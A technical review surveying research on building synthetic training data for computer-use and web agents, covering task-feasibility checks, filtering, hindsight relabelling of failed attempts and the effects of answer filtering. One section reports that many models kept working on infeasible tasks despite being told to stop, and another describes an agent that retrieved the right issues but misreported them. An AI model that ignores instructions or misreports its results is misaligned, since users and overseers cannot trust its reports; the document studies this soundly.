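Jung, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *ProCUA-SFT Technical Report*, describe a dataset of 93,000 recorded attempts at desktop tasks. One model, Kimi-K2.5, writes the tasks, checks them and carries them out:

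1. A program sets up a desktop, often with real spreadsheets or presentations on it, and takes a screenshot.
2. The model receives the screenshot and a setup record, which lists the files on the disk and the programs that are running. It writes a goal and five yes-or-no questions about what the goal requires.
3. The same model, now prompted as a judge, answers each question from the screenshot and the setup record.
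4. If every answer is yes, the agent starts work on the goal.
5. If any answer is no, the model sees the questions and answers and writes a new goal, up to a fixed number of rounds.

For the Q3 report, the questions might be whether `Q3.xlsx` is on the desktop and whether a spreadsheet program is installed. If the file isn't there, the model can pick one that exists. The setup record matters because much of what an agent can use, such as a file in a closed folder, isn't visible at the start. Limiting goals to what the screenshot shows would rule out many good tasks.

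The judge never opens the file, though, and the model that wrote the goal also chose the questions. If `Q3.xlsx` exists but has no revenue column, the goal still passes unless one of the questions is about columns.

The judge rejects a sound goal if it mistakenly answers no to any of the five questions. If it answered each question correctly 95% of the time, independently, it would accept a sound goal with probability $0.95^5 \approx 0.77$ and reject the other 23%. Rejecting a sound goal does little harm here, because the model only has to write another one.

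Training on the data raised UI-TARS 7B, an open agent model, from 26.3% to 45.0% on OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 realistic desktop tasks. Training the same model on AgentNet, a set of 22,500 human demonstrations, lowered its score to 10% or less. These results provide very little evidence about the precondition questions. Jung and colleagues ran the judge on only part of the data and don't compare that part with the rest. Their recorded attempts were also longer than AgentNet's, and some of their starting desktops came from OSWorld's setup files.

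### Repairing the website to fit the task

ProCUA-SFT changes the goal to suit the computer, whereas Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, mostly change the environment to suit the goal. They had a language model write 500 small websites, such as shops, banks and health services, each with 15 to 30 pages, a database and a set of tasks. Only 48.6% of the tasks could be done.

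One task was to buy a wireless mouse for under $30 and place the order. The shop looked fine, but it had four faults:

| Fault | Repair |
|---|---|
| The cart page is missing | Add it and link it to the product and checkout pages |
| The mouse costs $24.99 in the product list and $34.99 on its own page | Show the database price, $24.99, on both |
| "Add to cart" changes the page but not the cart's contents in the database | Make the button update the database |
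| The success check looks for a placed order, but no button places one | Add one |

No agent could have completed this task, however good it was.

The repair process starts with an ordinary program that looks for broken links, unreachable pages and invalid database fields. Four verifiers based on GPT-4 then check the layout, the content, the consistency between pages and whether the tasks can be done. To check that a task can be done, the system searches for a sequence of actions, up to a maximum length, that meets the task's success condition. It repairs the most serious faults first, unless they depend on other repairs, and then rechecks only the affected pages and tasks.

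After three rounds of repair, 90.7% of the tasks were feasible, and the final figure was 94.8%. The ordinary program alone reached 53.2%, and a single GPT-4 verifier reached 70.4%.

Finding a path that works is much better evidence that a task can be done than a judge's approval. But the same search determines when to stop repairing and produces the 94.8% figure, so a bug in it could inflate that figure. Zhang and colleagues therefore wrote a second search program, which found 92.9% of a sample feasible. They also replayed 240 tasks themselves and judged 91.7% of them executable.

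They trained a very small agent, with under 10 million parameters, by reinforcement learning and tested it on three existing benchmarks:

| Training websites | WebArena | WebShop | MiniWoB++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrepaired | 12.4% | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Repaired, with a reward only for finishing | 14.7% | 37.2% | 48.5% |
| Repaired, with rewards for progress as well | 18.6% | 43.8% | 55.4% |

The gain from the first row to the second on WebArena is within the margin of error, but the other two are clearer.

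A further experiment on unseen synthetic websites comes closer to isolating feasibility. Removing only the feasibility verifier cut the share of feasible tasks to 75.6% and the trained agent's success rate from 58.7% to 38.5%. The success rate fell less when other verifiers were removed, to 44.9% without the content verifier and 48.8% without the consistency verifier. When the researchers introduced faults into working websites, missing buttons and impossible success conditions did the most harm. Bad content, such as placeholder text, was much more common in the original sites.

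This is good evidence that infeasible tasks hurt reinforcement learning. The effect could well be smaller in instruction tuning, where a verifier would discard most failed attempts before training.

### Requiring a working solution

Another approach is to require a solution along with the task. *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (Chae, Park and Ritter, 2026) used a coding agent to copy 149 real websites and write about 50 tasks for each. Each task includes a program that the system runs to check that the task can be done. If the task is to find the cheapest apartment in Columbus, Ohio, the program sorts the listings by price and returns the first one, which becomes the expected answer.

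The program queries the site's data directly, but the agent has to use the web page. If the page's search box is broken, the program can still complete the task but the agent can't. Human reviewers found that on the copied sites, search worked 81% of the time and filters worked 88% of the time. They judged 90% of a small sample of tasks to be doable. Only 76% of the automatic success checks were correct. The most common cause of errors was that resetting a site filled its database with different random data.

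Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SKT*, combine a reference solution with several other checks. Their aim is to train agents to use skills, which are packages of instructions and files for a particular kind of job, such as producing a financial report. DeepSeek V4 Pro writes each task from one to three skills, along with a grader and a reference solution. The task then goes through these steps:

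1. **Rule checks.** A program confirms that nothing is missing from the package and runs the reference solution in a clean workspace. The solution must get full marks from the grader.
2. **Review.** DeepSeek V4 Pro, acting as an agent, checks that the instruction specifies the required output and where to save it, that all the necessary information is available, and that nothing gives away the answer.
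3. **Trial with and without the skills.** An agent attempts the task once with the skills and once without them. The first attempt must score higher.
4. **Difficulty trial.** A smaller model attempts the task five times with the skills. If it gets full marks three or more times, the task is too easy.
5. **Repair.** When a check fails, a repair step receives the failure report and revises the whole package. The task then goes back to step 1, because the revision may have broken something that worked before. The pipeline drops a task when it runs out of repair attempts.

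The review in step 2 is needed because a reference solution can pass even when the instruction leaves out something the grader requires. The model that writes the solution has information about the grader, so it might save its result as `summary.csv`, the name the grader requires, when the instruction asks only for "a summary file". The reference solution would get full marks, but an agent that saved the same table as `report.csv` would get none.

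The difficulty trial rejects only easy tasks, so a task can still pass if the smaller model fails it five times. The trial with and without the skills can send hard tasks to repair, because the scores are equal if the agent fails both times. If an agent completes a hard but sound task 20% of the time with the skills and never without them, and the grader gives no partial credit, the task has only a 20% chance of passing this check.

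Four models attempted each of the pipeline's 4,000 tasks in two different agent programs, with retries. For 85% of the 32,000 combinations of task, model and agent program, at least one attempt passed the final checks, so most of the tasks were almost certainly feasible.

Training Qwen3.5-9B on these attempts raised its score on SkillsBench, a benchmark of skill use, from 5.8 to 15.8 out of 100. Training it on similar data made without any verification or repair lowered its scores on all four benchmarks in the study. But Tan and colleagues removed the checks on tasks and the checks on attempts together, so failed attempts at good tasks could have caused the lower scores.

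### Checking mathematics problems through their solutions

*Code2Math* tests whether a mathematics problem can be solved by having a proposed solution checked, since the problem has no files or buttons to inspect. An agent that can run Python starts from an existing problem and its solution. It explores variations of the problem by calculating examples, looking for patterns and searching for counterexamples, then writes a harder problem with a solution.

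A second agent checks the problem for obvious errors, then checks each step of the solution. If every step is valid, the problem has at least one solution. A third agent decides whether the problem has become harder in an interesting way, not just by requiring longer arithmetic. If either check fails, the first agent tries again, up to 20 attempts in all.

The researchers ran the process with five different models on 100 starting problems, then had GPT-5.2 judge the accepted problems separately.

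| Model | Accepted problems that GPT-5.2 certified | Average failed attempts per accepted problem | Failures on solvability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98 of 98 | 1.56 | 0.46 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (reasoning) | 94 of 98 | 3.10 | 2.08 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (chat) | 83 of 94 | 4.11 | 2.65 |
| Seed-2.0-Pro | 83 of 97 | 2.57 | 0.78 |
| Kimi-K2 | 74 of 90 | 6.55 | 5.71 |

Kimi-K2's problems failed the solvability check most often, and those that passed were also the least reliable. The same model wrote and checked the problems in each run, so a weaker model probably made more mistakes and missed more of them. A human reviewer with postgraduate training in mathematics agreed with GPT-5.2 on 126 of 127 problems it had certified. This suggests that the problems GPT-5.2 accepted were reliable, but it doesn't show whether good problems were rejected.

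The system must reject some solvable problems, because it discards a problem whenever its proposed solution has a flaw, even if the problem can be solved another way. The researchers acknowledge this. Kimi-K2 had nearly six solvability failures for each accepted problem, so many sound problems could have been lost, but nobody has counted them.

For the training experiment, they used GLM-5.3-Flash to evolve a separate set of 2,500 problems and trained two Qwen3 models with and without the new problems. Average accuracy on three years of AIME problems rose from 39.9% to 44.4% for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 55.6% to 60.2% for the 14-billion-parameter model. The models trained on the new problems also had more data, and the experiment did not include models trained on an equal number of additional ordinary problems. Another model, Qwen3-30B, wrote the training solutions, so the solvability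 check covered the problems but not the answers that the trained models learned from.

### Why a failed attempt proves little

A simpler approach is to drop every task that a strong model never completes, as *X-Coder* did with GPT-5. One success shows that a task can be done, if the verifier is right about it. But repeated failure doesn't show whether a task is infeasible or just hard, so this filter can also drop hard tasks, which are often the ones a developer most wants to keep.

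*AgentSynth* shows how large this problem can be. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSynth*, build long computer tasks from short ones that an agent has already completed. The agent carries out a simple task, a verifier checks the screenshots, and another model proposes a small follow-up task from wherever the first one ended. After several of these, a model combines them into a single request. (If the agent completes only part of a small task, a model rewrites the description to match what it did.)

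Human reviewers judged 91 of 100 sampled tasks to be feasible and realistic, about the same share as in the audits of the repaired and copied websites. Some of the other nine may have been feasible but unrealistic, since the reviewers answered a single question about both. The verifier was right 88% of the time.

But when agents received only the combined request, they completed 18% of the tasks made from one small task and 4% of those made from six. If each of the longest tasks had a 4% chance of success per attempt, a filter that dropped tasks after six failed attempts would discard about 78% of them, most of which could be done. If the chance varied between tasks but still averaged 4%, the filter would discard more.

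As a larger example, suppose that out of 1,000 tasks, 100 are infeasible, 300 are hard (a 5% chance of success per attempt), and 600 are moderate (a 50% chance). The filter drops every task with no successful attempts.

| Trial | Infeasible tasks dropped | Hard tasks dropped | Moderate tasks dropped | Share of dropped tasks that were infeasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 attempts | 100 | 232 | 19 | 28% |
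| 20 attempts | 100 | 108 | 0 | 48% |
| 5 attempts with a hint | 100 | 23 | 0 | 81% |

The last row assumes that a hint raises the chance of success to 40% on hard tasks and 90% on moderate ones. A hint works better than extra attempts here because it can help the agent solve hard tasks but not infeasible ones. The agent can later train on the task without the hint, so the task stays just as hard.

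Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) use this idea in *Agent World Model in the Wild*. Their pipeline makes six attempts at each task, three of them with a hint. The attempts draw on 18 combinations of three models and six agent programs, so that a good task is less likely to be rejected because of one model's weakness. In the one task they describe in detail, one of the three attempts with a hint succeeded. They also require a checking program, an LLM judge and an agent that inspects the computer to agree on the result of every attempt. This should reduce the risk of accepting an infeasible task because a failed attempt was judged a success. The 341 tasks that passed are still hard, and GPT-6-Astra solves only about 60% of them.

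Even so, a task might be feasible when all six attempts at it fail. A reference solution or a path found by search avoids this problem, because it shows that the task can be done whether or not a solver succeeds. But a person or program has to produce the solution first, which is hardest for the tasks furthest beyond current models.

### Whether agents notice that a task is infeasible

Checks before training would matter less if agents reliably stopped when they met an infeasible task. In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents do this by deliberately making tasks infeasible. They had three strong models attempt tasks from four existing benchmarks, then removed the tools that every successful attempt at a task had used. For example, if every successful attempt to pay a bill used the payment tool, they removed that tool. Two annotators checked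 283 of the resulting tasks and confirmed that 94.7% were infeasible.

The prompt told each model to decide whether the task was feasible before starting, and to stop if it wasn't. Many models carried on anyway:

| Model working alone | Infeasible tasks it continued with | Tokens used when it continued, compared with stopping |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23.5% | 4.5 times as many |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.3% | 2.3 times |
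| Qwen3.5-397B | 44.7% | 2.7 times |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.6% | 2.9 times |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 73.9% | 5.0 times |

Models that were better at completing tasks were not always better at stopping when a task was infeasible. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the highest success rate on the original tasks, but it continued with more than half of the infeasible ones. Larger Qwen3.5 models did better than smaller ones, while the largest Llama 3.1 model did worse than the 70-billion-parameter version. An agent not explicitly told to consider feasibility would presumably continue even more often.

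Splitting the work between two models greatly reduced how often they continued with infeasible tasks. One model planned the task and listed what it needed, and the other carried out the plan. Qwen3.5-122B continued with 57.8% of the infeasible tasks when it worked alone. When it planned and GPT-OSS-120B carried out the plan, the rate fell to 2.6%. Changing the planner affected the rate much more than changing the other model. Part of the improvement could come from the planner refusing too readily, since a planner that refused every task would score a perfect 0%.

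Cheng and colleagues also report that models often produced the correct result without the missing tools, and they suspect that the models had memorised benchmark answers. But for every model and benchmark, the number of reported successes equals the number of infeasible tasks on which the model continued. They therefore appear to have counted every such attempt as a success, whether or not the result was right.

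The main result still matters for synthetic data. If the check misses an infeasible task, the recorded attempt will often show an agent continuing anyway, and only a good verifier will keep it out of the training set. Removing every infeasible task has a drawback too, because Peng and colleagues found that models did not learn to flag unsolvable problems without examples of them. An easy way to make such examples is to remove a necessary tool from a working task and use a clear explanation of what is missing as the right answer.

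## Rewriting the instruction to fit the answer

A failed attempt at one task can be a correct attempt at another. Suppose a shopper asks an agent for the cheapest red jacket in an online shop. The agent opens the jacket page, sorts it by price and recommends the first jacket, which is blue. The answer is wrong, but changing the instruction to "Find the cheapest jacket" turns the same steps into a correct demonstration without another run of the agent.

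ProCUA-SFT rewrites goals too, but it does so before the agent starts work. AutoIF turns programs back into instructions, but only to check them. In the methods below, the response comes first and a model writes an instruction to match it. Some instructions match better than others:

| New instruction | Does the attempt satisfy it? |
|---|---|
| Find a jacket for under $40 | Yes |
| Find the cheapest jacket | Yes, if the page listed every jacket in the shop |
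| Open the jacket page, sort by price and name the first item | Yes, but hardly anyone would ask for this |
| Find the cheapest warm jacket | No, because the agent never checked whether it was warm |

If the agent had told the shopper that the jacket was red, none of these would help, because the reply would still contain a false statement.

### Writing instructions for existing text

The response doesn't have to come from a failed attempt, or from a model at all. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, used text that people had already published on the web:

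1. They trained a LLaMA model on 3,200 human-written examples in reverse, so that it learned to predict the instruction from the response.
2. This model wrote an instruction for each of 502,133 passages from web pages.
3. A second model, trained on the same 3,200 examples in the normal direction, rated each pair on a five-point scale.
4. They trained a new model on the top-rated pairs and the original examples, had it rate all the pairs again, and trained the final model on its selection.

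Only 41,821 pairs, about 8%, made the final selection. The model kept improving as Li and colleagues added selected pairs, but training on unselected web pairs did not make it better at following instructions, however many they used. This is a large effect for a filter, but the starting material was poor, since many passages on the web are not a good reply to any request.

With GPT-4 as the judge, the 65-billion-parameter version beat text-davinci-003 on 84% of requests. Guanaco, a model of the same size trained on 9,000 human-written examples from the same source as the 3,200, scored 72%. The web data raised the MMLU score from 54.8% to 59.0% but lowered the score on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, from 82.8% to 78.9%.

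Web pages also don't sound like a helpful assistant. Li and colleagues therefore added a sentence specifying which style to use to every training example, with one sentence for the human-written examples and another for the web text.

### Writing tasks for existing code

Much public code already comes with comments describing what it does, so the code can serve as the answer and the comment as the instruction. When Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Magicoder*, trained models on such pairs of comments and functions from open-source projects, the models got worse. A comment written for a colleague who can see the rest of the program is probably a poor substitute for a request.

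Wei and colleagues' own method, OSS-Instruct, uses public code only as inspiration. A teacher model reads up to 15 lines from a random file, then writes a new problem and solution. In one case, a single line of shell script led to a task about generating an error file from a dataset. Training on the resulting 75,000 examples raised CodeLlama-Python 7B from 37.8% to 60.4% on HumanEval. But the teacher still writes the answer after the task, so wrong answers can arise just as they do in Self-Instruct. The researchers deliberately kept incomplete solutions because they believed a model could still learn from them.

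*InverseCoder* (2024) reverses the order by taking the code from an existing instruction dataset and having a model write new instructions for it. Its researchers compared it with StarCoder2-Instruct, which has the same concepts step as SelfCodeAlign. Both methods used the same starting model and code. The model trained on the new instructions scored 76.2% on HumanEval, compared with 71.3% for StarCoder2-Instruct, and the process took about a twentieth of the time. The two models scored within a point of each other on MBPP.

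A new instruction can make failed code correct. For example, the odd-numbers function that failed its HumanEval test is correct if the new instruction asks for the sum of the odd numbers in the second, fourth and sixth places.

The function that divided a sum by one less than the number of values is harder to match with a useful instruction. An accurate instruction would ask for that calculation, which almost nobody wants. A model that misses the subtraction will more likely write "Return the average of a list", and the pair will be wrong again. In one experiment, *InverseCoder* dropped new problems whose inputs crashed the original code. This function runs on most lists without crashing, so the incorrect pair could well pass that check.

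### Hindsight relabelling

The idea of rewriting the goal after a failure comes from reinforcement learning in robotics. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a hockey player who hits the puck past the right side of the net. The shot would have gone in if the net had been further to the right, so the player can learn from it how to hit a target there.

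The first test of hindsight relabelling was a puzzle in which an agent has to turn one string of zeros and ones into another by flipping one digit at a time. The agent is penalised on every move until its string matches the target. If the target is 1011 and the agent ends at 0110, it has learned almost nothing. Hindsight relabelling stores the attempt a second time with 0110 as the target, which makes it a success. The standard algorithm solved the puzzle for strings of up to 13 digits, which have 8,192 possible values. With relabelling, it solved strings of up to 50 digits, which have about a million billion possible values.

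The new goal in these experiments is always right because a program computes it. If a robot arm pushes a box to the wrong place, the new goal is the position where the box ended up. The result of an agent's attempt at a shopping task can't be given as coordinates, so a model has to describe it in words, and the description can be wrong.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers*, applied the idea to language models but avoided this difficulty. They used a script to check responses to reasoning problems with known answers, and it rewrote each instruction to reflect whether the response was right. A wrong answer was in effect paired with a request for a wrong answer, so the model could learn from its failures as well as its successes.

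Across 12 tasks, a small Google model trained this way averaged 68%, compared with 56% when it trained only on its correct answers. More than half of that lead came from two tasks about tracking shuffled objects. The method also adds a term to the loss that keeps the model's answers varied. Without that term, the score on a task about geometric shapes fell from 90% to 47%. Training on correct answers alone scored 67% on that task, so relabelling was not the only reason for the improvement. The script needs the right answer, so the method can't be used on newly generated tasks that have no answer key.

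### AgentHER

Ding (2026), in *AgentHER*, applies relabelling to agents, where a model has to write the new goal. GPT-3.5 Turbo, chosen because it was weak, made 3,000 failed and 500 successful attempts at tasks from WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites such as shops and forums. The failures then went through four stages:

1. **Failure analysis.** A classifier assigns each failure to one of six types, such as an incomplete attempt or a violated constraint. It discards attempts that achieved nothing useful and those with serious faults, such as made-up observations.
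2. **Outcome.** GPT-4o mini lists what the agent actually found or did, using only what appears in the attempt.
3. **New instruction.** GPT-4o mini writes a request that the attempt would satisfy and gives its confidence from 0 to 1. Qwen2.5-72B, a model from a different developer, then reads the request and the full attempt and gives its own score. Both have to reach a threshold, and 0.5 worked best. If they don't, GPT-4o mini can try again, up to three attempts in all.
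4. **Training data.** The new instruction and the unchanged attempt become an ordinary training example. They also become a preference pair, in which the attempt goes better with the new instruction than with the original one.

This produced 2,144 usable examples from the 3,000 failures, for $2.98 and 26 minutes of processing. Ding also ran the process on ToolBench, a benchmark of tasks that use online APIs, and trained several models. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B on tasks it had not trained on.

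| Training data | WebArena | ToolBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.2% | 44.6% |
| Failures with their original instructions | 13.9% | 54.8% |
| Successes only | 17.8% | 61.2% |
| Successes, plus workflows extracted from them | 22.4% | 66.4% |
| Successes and relabelled failures | 26.5% | 72.6% |

The gains over training on successes alone were similar for larger models, at about eight points for GPT-4o on both benchmarks. Failed attempts that were incomplete or broke a constraint helped most, while those that ended in a tool error helped very little.

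Ding then removed or changed parts of the method. Three doctoral students also judged a sample of relabelled examples, which gives a rare measurement of how often the new instruction was wrong.

| Version | WebArena | Wrong labels among those accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 26.5% | 2.9% |
| One model as both judges | 26.0% | 4.4% |
| One judge | 25.7% | 5.9% |
| No preference pairs | 24.0% | 2.9% |
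| No failure analysis | 23.8% | 7.5% |
| No confidence threshold | 22.3% | 15.0% |
| Random instructions | 20.4% | not measured |

The last row is the most surprising. Adding failures with randomly chosen instructions still beat training on the successes alone by 2.6 points, out of a total gain of 8.7. So some of the gain probably comes just from training on more websites and actions. The accuracy of the instructions seems to matter for the rest.

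The second judge made much less difference to the trained model. The 0.8-point difference is fewer than two of the 200 test tasks. The second judge halved the error rate to 2.9%, but that is only about four bad examples out of 137, so the true rate could easily be 1% or 6%. If the 137 examples came from the 169 that the single judge had accepted, as seems likely, the second judge rejected about 26 valid examples along with about six bad ones. The students found that over a third of the examples the confidence filter rejected were valid too.

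If no attempt passes both judges, a fallback can keep an instruction that GPT-4o mini alone rated at 80% of the threshold, so not every accepted example passed both.

### An example that two judges accepted

One of Ding's two worked examples appears to be wrong. The original task was to list which of the user's open issues (reported problems) in a software project had not been updated for 30 days. The agent found 11 open issues, kept the eight updated within the last 30 days, and reported "8 open issues, all recent, no stale issues found".

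If 11 issues were open and eight were recent, the other three were what the user wanted, so the agent had the answer and missed it. AgentHER's failure analysis instead concluded that no issues matched the request. AgentHER then rewrote the instruction to ask for a list of all open issues assigned to the user, with their labels and dates. Both judges accepted this, with scores of 0.86 and 0.91, because the attempt had returned 11 issues. But the agent's final reply still gives the number of open issues as eight, so a model trained on this example learns to retrieve the right list and then report it incorrectly.

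If there really had been no old issues, the agent's reply would have correctly answered the original question, and there would have been no reason to change the instruction.

The other example began as a request for a Michelin-starred Italian restaurant in Hangzhou that was open after 9 pm on Sundays and had vegan menus. No such restaurant turned up, so the new request was for the best-rated Italian restaurant in the city with a vegan menu. The judges' explanation refers to a restaurant rated at least 4.5, but that alone doesn't show that it was the best rated.

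### Learn-by-Interact: many instructions from one attempt

*Learn-by-interact* (Su, Sun and colleagues, 2025) relabels parts of an attempt as well as the whole. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reads the documentation for a website or program, writes three tasks per document in the style of Self-Instruct, and attempts them. It then writes new instructions for every unbroken stretch of each attempt, a process called backward construction. Some instructions summarise the steps, and others state their purpose.

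An attempt with $n$ actions has

$$\frac{n(n+1)}{2}$$

such stretches, so ten actions give 55. In the jacket example, the first two actions alone could become "Show me the jackets, cheapest first", which is a perfectly reasonable request. This saves a lot of work when attempts are slow or expensive.

Many of the resulting examples were poor. An example passed only if both Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged it coherent, natural, reasonable and in agreement with its instruction. On WebArena, 10,456 of 32,319 examples passed. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, a quarter did. Even an instruction written directly from the agent's actions often wasn't good enough, perhaps because many stretches of those actions start or stop at an odd point.

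Su and colleagues compared the data with data from the same pipeline without backward construction, which kept the original instructions.

| Model | Benchmark | Untrained | Original instructions | Backward construction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codestral 22B | WebArena | 4.7% | 10.2% | 24.2% |
| Codestral 22B | OSWorld | 2.2% | 5.4% | 11.7% |
| CodeGemma 7B | WebArena | 3.3% | 6.2% | 14.6% |
| CodeGemma 7B | OSWorld | 0.0% | 1.4% | 6.5% |

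The improvement is large, but it comes both from new instructions that fit the attempts better and from having more of them. There were only 3,967 WebArena attempts, so keeping the original instructions would give at most that many examples.

They also trained Codestral on stretches of different lengths, keeping the number of training tokens the same. On WebArena it scored 13.5% with stretches of fewer than five steps, 10.6% with stretches of ten or more, and 15.4% with a mixture of lengths. Short stretches may work better than long ones because they occur as parts of many different tasks.

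The process takes a lot of model calls, and it needs documentation to start from, which many internal company tools don't have.

### What a new instruction cannot fix

Changing the instruction can make it match the response, but it doesn't make the response true. Suppose a web page claims that people use only 10% of their brains. Instruction backtranslation might pair it with "How much of our brain do we use?", which fits the passage. The rating step includes no search for evidence, so the judge would have to recognize the claim as a myth on its own to reject the pair. Relabelling works best when the response is accurate but answers the wrong question, as with the blue jacket.

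Relabelled tasks also tend to be easier, because hindsight relabelling often removes the conditions that the agent failed to meet, whereas Evol-Instruct adds conditions. If the agent keeps ignoring colours, the relabelled data will contain many searches for jackets but very few for red ones. AgentHER prompts the model to write a request as complex as the original, but the restaurant request still lost two of its conditions.

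This may matter less in practice than one would expect. Ding tested the models on ordinary WebArena tasks, not relabelled ones, and they still improved. The new instructions also covered 14 of 18 clusters of similar tasks, compared with 11 for the successful attempts. One of the added clusters was comparing price ranges. But after two more rounds of collecting and relabelling failures, the success rate rose only from 26.5% to 28.2%, and the share of failures that could be relabelled fell each time.

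Relabelling can also remove useful examples of infeasible tasks. If an instruction asks for a Michelin-starred Italian restaurant in Hangzhou and there isn't one, relabelling removes the condition that made the request impossible, so the example can't teach a model to point out the problem.

### Checking the new instruction

A model asked to describe what an agent achieved will usually describe something, even if the agent achieved nothing. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lets the model decline. When a robot is told to put a green container in a bowl but puts a roll of tape in the bowl instead, a model watches the video and writes a new command that matches what the robot did. If the robot only moved about without touching anything, the model can answer "Nothing", and the system doesn't use that attempt as a source of new commands.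 In a separate step, the model judges whether each attempt in a group fulfils the new command, and it can answer "unsure". Removing either option made training less effective.

As in Hindsight Experience Replay, the robot trains on both the original command and the new one, so it still gets credit for doing what it was asked. Training on both reduces the risk of a model becoming good only at the things it does by accident. After 160 attempts with a physical robot, the success rate on the original command was 56%, compared with 22% for the same training without relabelling.

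Accurate labels were essential here. Xu and colleagues reached 94% success on a simulated task of closing a microwave, but success fell to 0% when they shuffled the new commands among the attempts. The random instructions in AgentHER did far less damage, possibly because that model also trained on 500 real successes, while the robot started with none. An adapted version of the method by Zhang and colleagues reached only 1.5% success on another set of robot tasks, compared with 22.8% for training without relabelling.

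The most direct check is to run the agent again on the new task. Kirtania, Biyani and colleagues (2025) do this in *Improving Language Agents through BREW* to build a collection of written advice that an agent can consult, rather than to train the model. A model summarises a failed attempt and writes a task to suit it, then the agent tries that task from the beginning. About half of the failures became successes. The other half may include faulty tasks, but an agent can also fail a sound task that it managed the first time.

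With Kirtania and colleagues' best search method, adding the relabelled attempts raised the success rate on OSWorld from 56.8% to 61.7%, and on a spreadsheet benchmark from 46.8% to 48.5%. The collection came from only 20 or 30 training tasks per benchmark, so these gains could depend heavily on the choice of tasks.

Running the agent again loses much of the time that relabelling saves. For OSWorld, repeating ten tasks took about 25 minutes, while summarising the failures and writing the new tasks took five. AgentHER relabelled 3,000 failures in about the time those ten repeats took. A new task also has no hand-written test, so something still has to judge whether the second attempt succeeded.

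## What filtering does to the trained model

Removing wrong answers makes a dataset more accurate, but it can make the trained model worse. In the SelfCodeAlign experiment, the model did best when trained only on answers that had passed their tests. Two larger studies from 2025 found no such benefit. In both, the answers came mostly from DeepSeek-R1, a strong model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before answering.

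### When filtering did not help

Ahmad, Narenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *OpenCodeReasoning*, collected 28,904 programming-contest questions and had DeepSeek-R1 write many solutions to each. Nearly all the questions should be sound because they came from real contests, so filtering only had to remove wrong answers. The CodeContests dataset supplied tests for 445,618 of the solutions. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model separately on all of these tested solutions, on the ones that passed, and on an equal number that failed every test.

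| Training solutions | Examples | LiveCodeBench | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 445,618 | 54.1% | 16.6% |
| Passed the tests | 151,251 | 47.0% | 15.3% |
| Failed every test | 151,251 | 52.3% | 15.5% |

The model trained on failing solutions solved about 15 more of the 279 LiveCodeBench problems than the one trained on passing solutions. The two models scored almost the same on CodeContests. Ahmad and colleagues kept the failing solutions in their dataset because they thought a wide range of questions mattered more than correct answers.

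Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, compared many answer filters while working out how best to build reasoning data. For each subject they generated 63,200 answers, applied a filter, and trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 31,600 of the remaining answers. To control for dataset size, they also trained the model on 31,600 answers chosen at random. The table shows the average score on three mathematics tests after training on mathematics answers, with standard errors of about one point.

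| Answers kept | Examples | Mathematics score |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63,200 | 65.6 |
| A random half | 31,600 | 64.8 |
| Those without long paragraphs | 31,600 | 64.5 |
| The longest | 31,600 | 63.9 |
| The shortest | 31,600 | 63.7 |
| Those entirely in English | 31,600 | 63.1 |
| Those picked by a simple text classifier | 31,600 | 62.8 |
| Those that agreed with the majority | 31,600 | 62.3 |
| Those that a GPT model approved | 31,600 | 61.4 |

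The two filters meant to keep correct answers came last, 2.5 and 3.4 points below the random half. These gaps are a little over two standard errors, so they may not be pure chance.

On code, the majority filter scored 26.6 and the random half 25.1, but keeping everything scored 27.4. On science, both correctness filters did worse than the random half, and keeping everything was best. No filter beat keeping everything by more than the margin of error in any subject, so Guha and colleagues dropped answer filtering from their pipeline.

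For their first dataset, OpenThoughts-114K, they compared mathematics answers with known ones and ran unit tests on code. They later trained models on a version without this verification. The scores are averages over mathematics, code and science tests.

| Model | With verification | Without verification |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 41.9 | 45.0 |
| 32 billion parameters | 64.5 | 62.1 |

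Verification may therefore hurt a small model and help a larger one. Both models trained on the same two datasets, so a difference in the amount or difficulty of the data can explain the reversal only if it affects small and large models differently. The pattern may not be general, since the linters Xing and colleagues used helped the smaller of their two models more.

### A filter that did help

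*FrontierSmith* (He, Mang and colleagues, 2026) found a clear gain from filtering, but its filter doesn't check whether answers are right. It rewrites contest problems into open-ended ones, much as Evol-Instruct rewrites instructions. For example, a program can efficiently find the cheapest network that connects a set of towns. If each town may have only a few connections, finding the cheapest network becomes impractical for large maps, so programs compete to find the cheapest one they can. A scoring program marks each solution from 0 to 1 instead of passing or failing it.

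A model first removes rewritten problems that don't look open-ended. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then writes ten solutions to each remaining problem, and a judge model decides which pairs use different strategies. The share of pairs that differ is the problem's "idea divergence". If six solutions use one strategy and four use another, $6 \times 4 = 24$ of the 45 pairs differ, so the divergence is $24/45 \approx 0.53$. The pipeline keeps the problems with the highest values, then ranks them again by how differently the solutions score on test inputs.

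They trained Qwen3.5-9B by reinforcement learning on 200 problems of each kind.

| Training problems | FrontierCS (out of 100) | ALE-bench (rating) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | 327 |
| Original contest problems | 5.4 | 397 |
| Rewritten, unfiltered | 8.6 | 564 |
| Rewritten and filtered | 10.6 | 634 |

The filter accounts for a little under a quarter of the total gain on both benchmarks. Every row used the same amount of data, so data quantity doesn't explain the gain. The scores are somewhat inflated because He and colleagues report the best of ten checkpoints, and they used only ten ALE-bench tasks.

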